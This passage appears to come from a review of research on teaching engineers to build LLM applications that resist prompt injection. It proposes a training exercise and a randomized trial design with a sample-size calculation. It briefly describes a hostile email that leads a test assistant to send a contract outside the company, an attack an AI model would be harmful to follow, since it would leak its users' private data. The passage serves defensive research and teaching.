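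Other participants took security seriously because they felt responsible for their users, or because they had seen how one of their own mistakes could cause serious damage. One said his focus changed when he realised how "catastrophic" a simple oversight could be. The researchers expect these motives to produce better results than fear of an audit. They base this on a psychological theory and on what participants said about their teams; the study did not compare the developers' code.

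The interviews give some support to training that uses an engineer's own product. A specialist could send a hostile email to a test copy of the assistant, let the engineer watch the assistant send a contract outside the company, then help the engineer change the permissions and repeat the attack. This would teach the danger and a remedy together. The idea is promising, but nobody in these studies tried it.

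### How to test whether training works

Beating a chatbot in a game shows that someone can attack that chatbot. Building a safer application also takes skills that a good attacker may never have practiced: noticing the danger in an ordinary task, choosing a suitable control, implementing it correctly, and defending it when a colleague wants to restore a feature it removed.

None of these studies measures whether training leads engineers to build safer LLM applications. The games record successful attacks, Kakkad and colleagues recorded students' opinions, and Assal and colleagues recorded developers' accounts of their work. The closest evidence that Assal and colleagues cite is a study of ordinary software in which a series of inexpensive workshops led developers to adopt better security practices. Better practices are stronger evidence of a safe product than opinions are, but they don't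 show that the product is safe.

A direct trial could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit professional application engineers and randomly divide them into four groups. One studies OWASP's lists, another plays an attack game, and a third has a specialist review a design with them. The comparison group spends the same time learning to make a model's answers more accurate.
2. A few weeks later, everyone builds an email assistant from the same description, using their usual tools, including coding assistants. Half of each group receives a description that asks for security, so the researchers can compare the effect of training with the effect of asking.
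3. Testers who do not know which group built which assistant attack each one by email. They adapt their attacks, and each assistant gets the same number of attempts.
4. The researchers record whether private data escaped, which permissions the engineer had granted, and how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed. An assistant that does nothing would be perfectly safe.
5. Three months later, the engineers build something different, such as a tool that sorts job applications, to show whether they can apply the lesson elsewhere.

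The trial would have to be much larger than the studies so far. Suppose 20% of untrained engineers would build an assistant that survives the attacks, and a useful course would raise this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a standard formula gives:

```
engineers per group = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 - 0.2)²
                    = 78.4
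```

The researchers would therefore need at least 79 people in each group, or 316 in total, and more if some dropped out. They would need many more to detect a smaller improvement. Paying that many professionals for several days' work would be expensive, which may help explain why researchers so often study students and ask for opinions.

A large company could run a cheaper version with its own staff. If it plans to assign security specialists to 60 product teams but can start with only 20, it could choose those 20 at random and have outside testers attack all 60 products before the other 40 teams get their specialists. The company would need the testers anyway, and the teams would be working on real products and deadlines.
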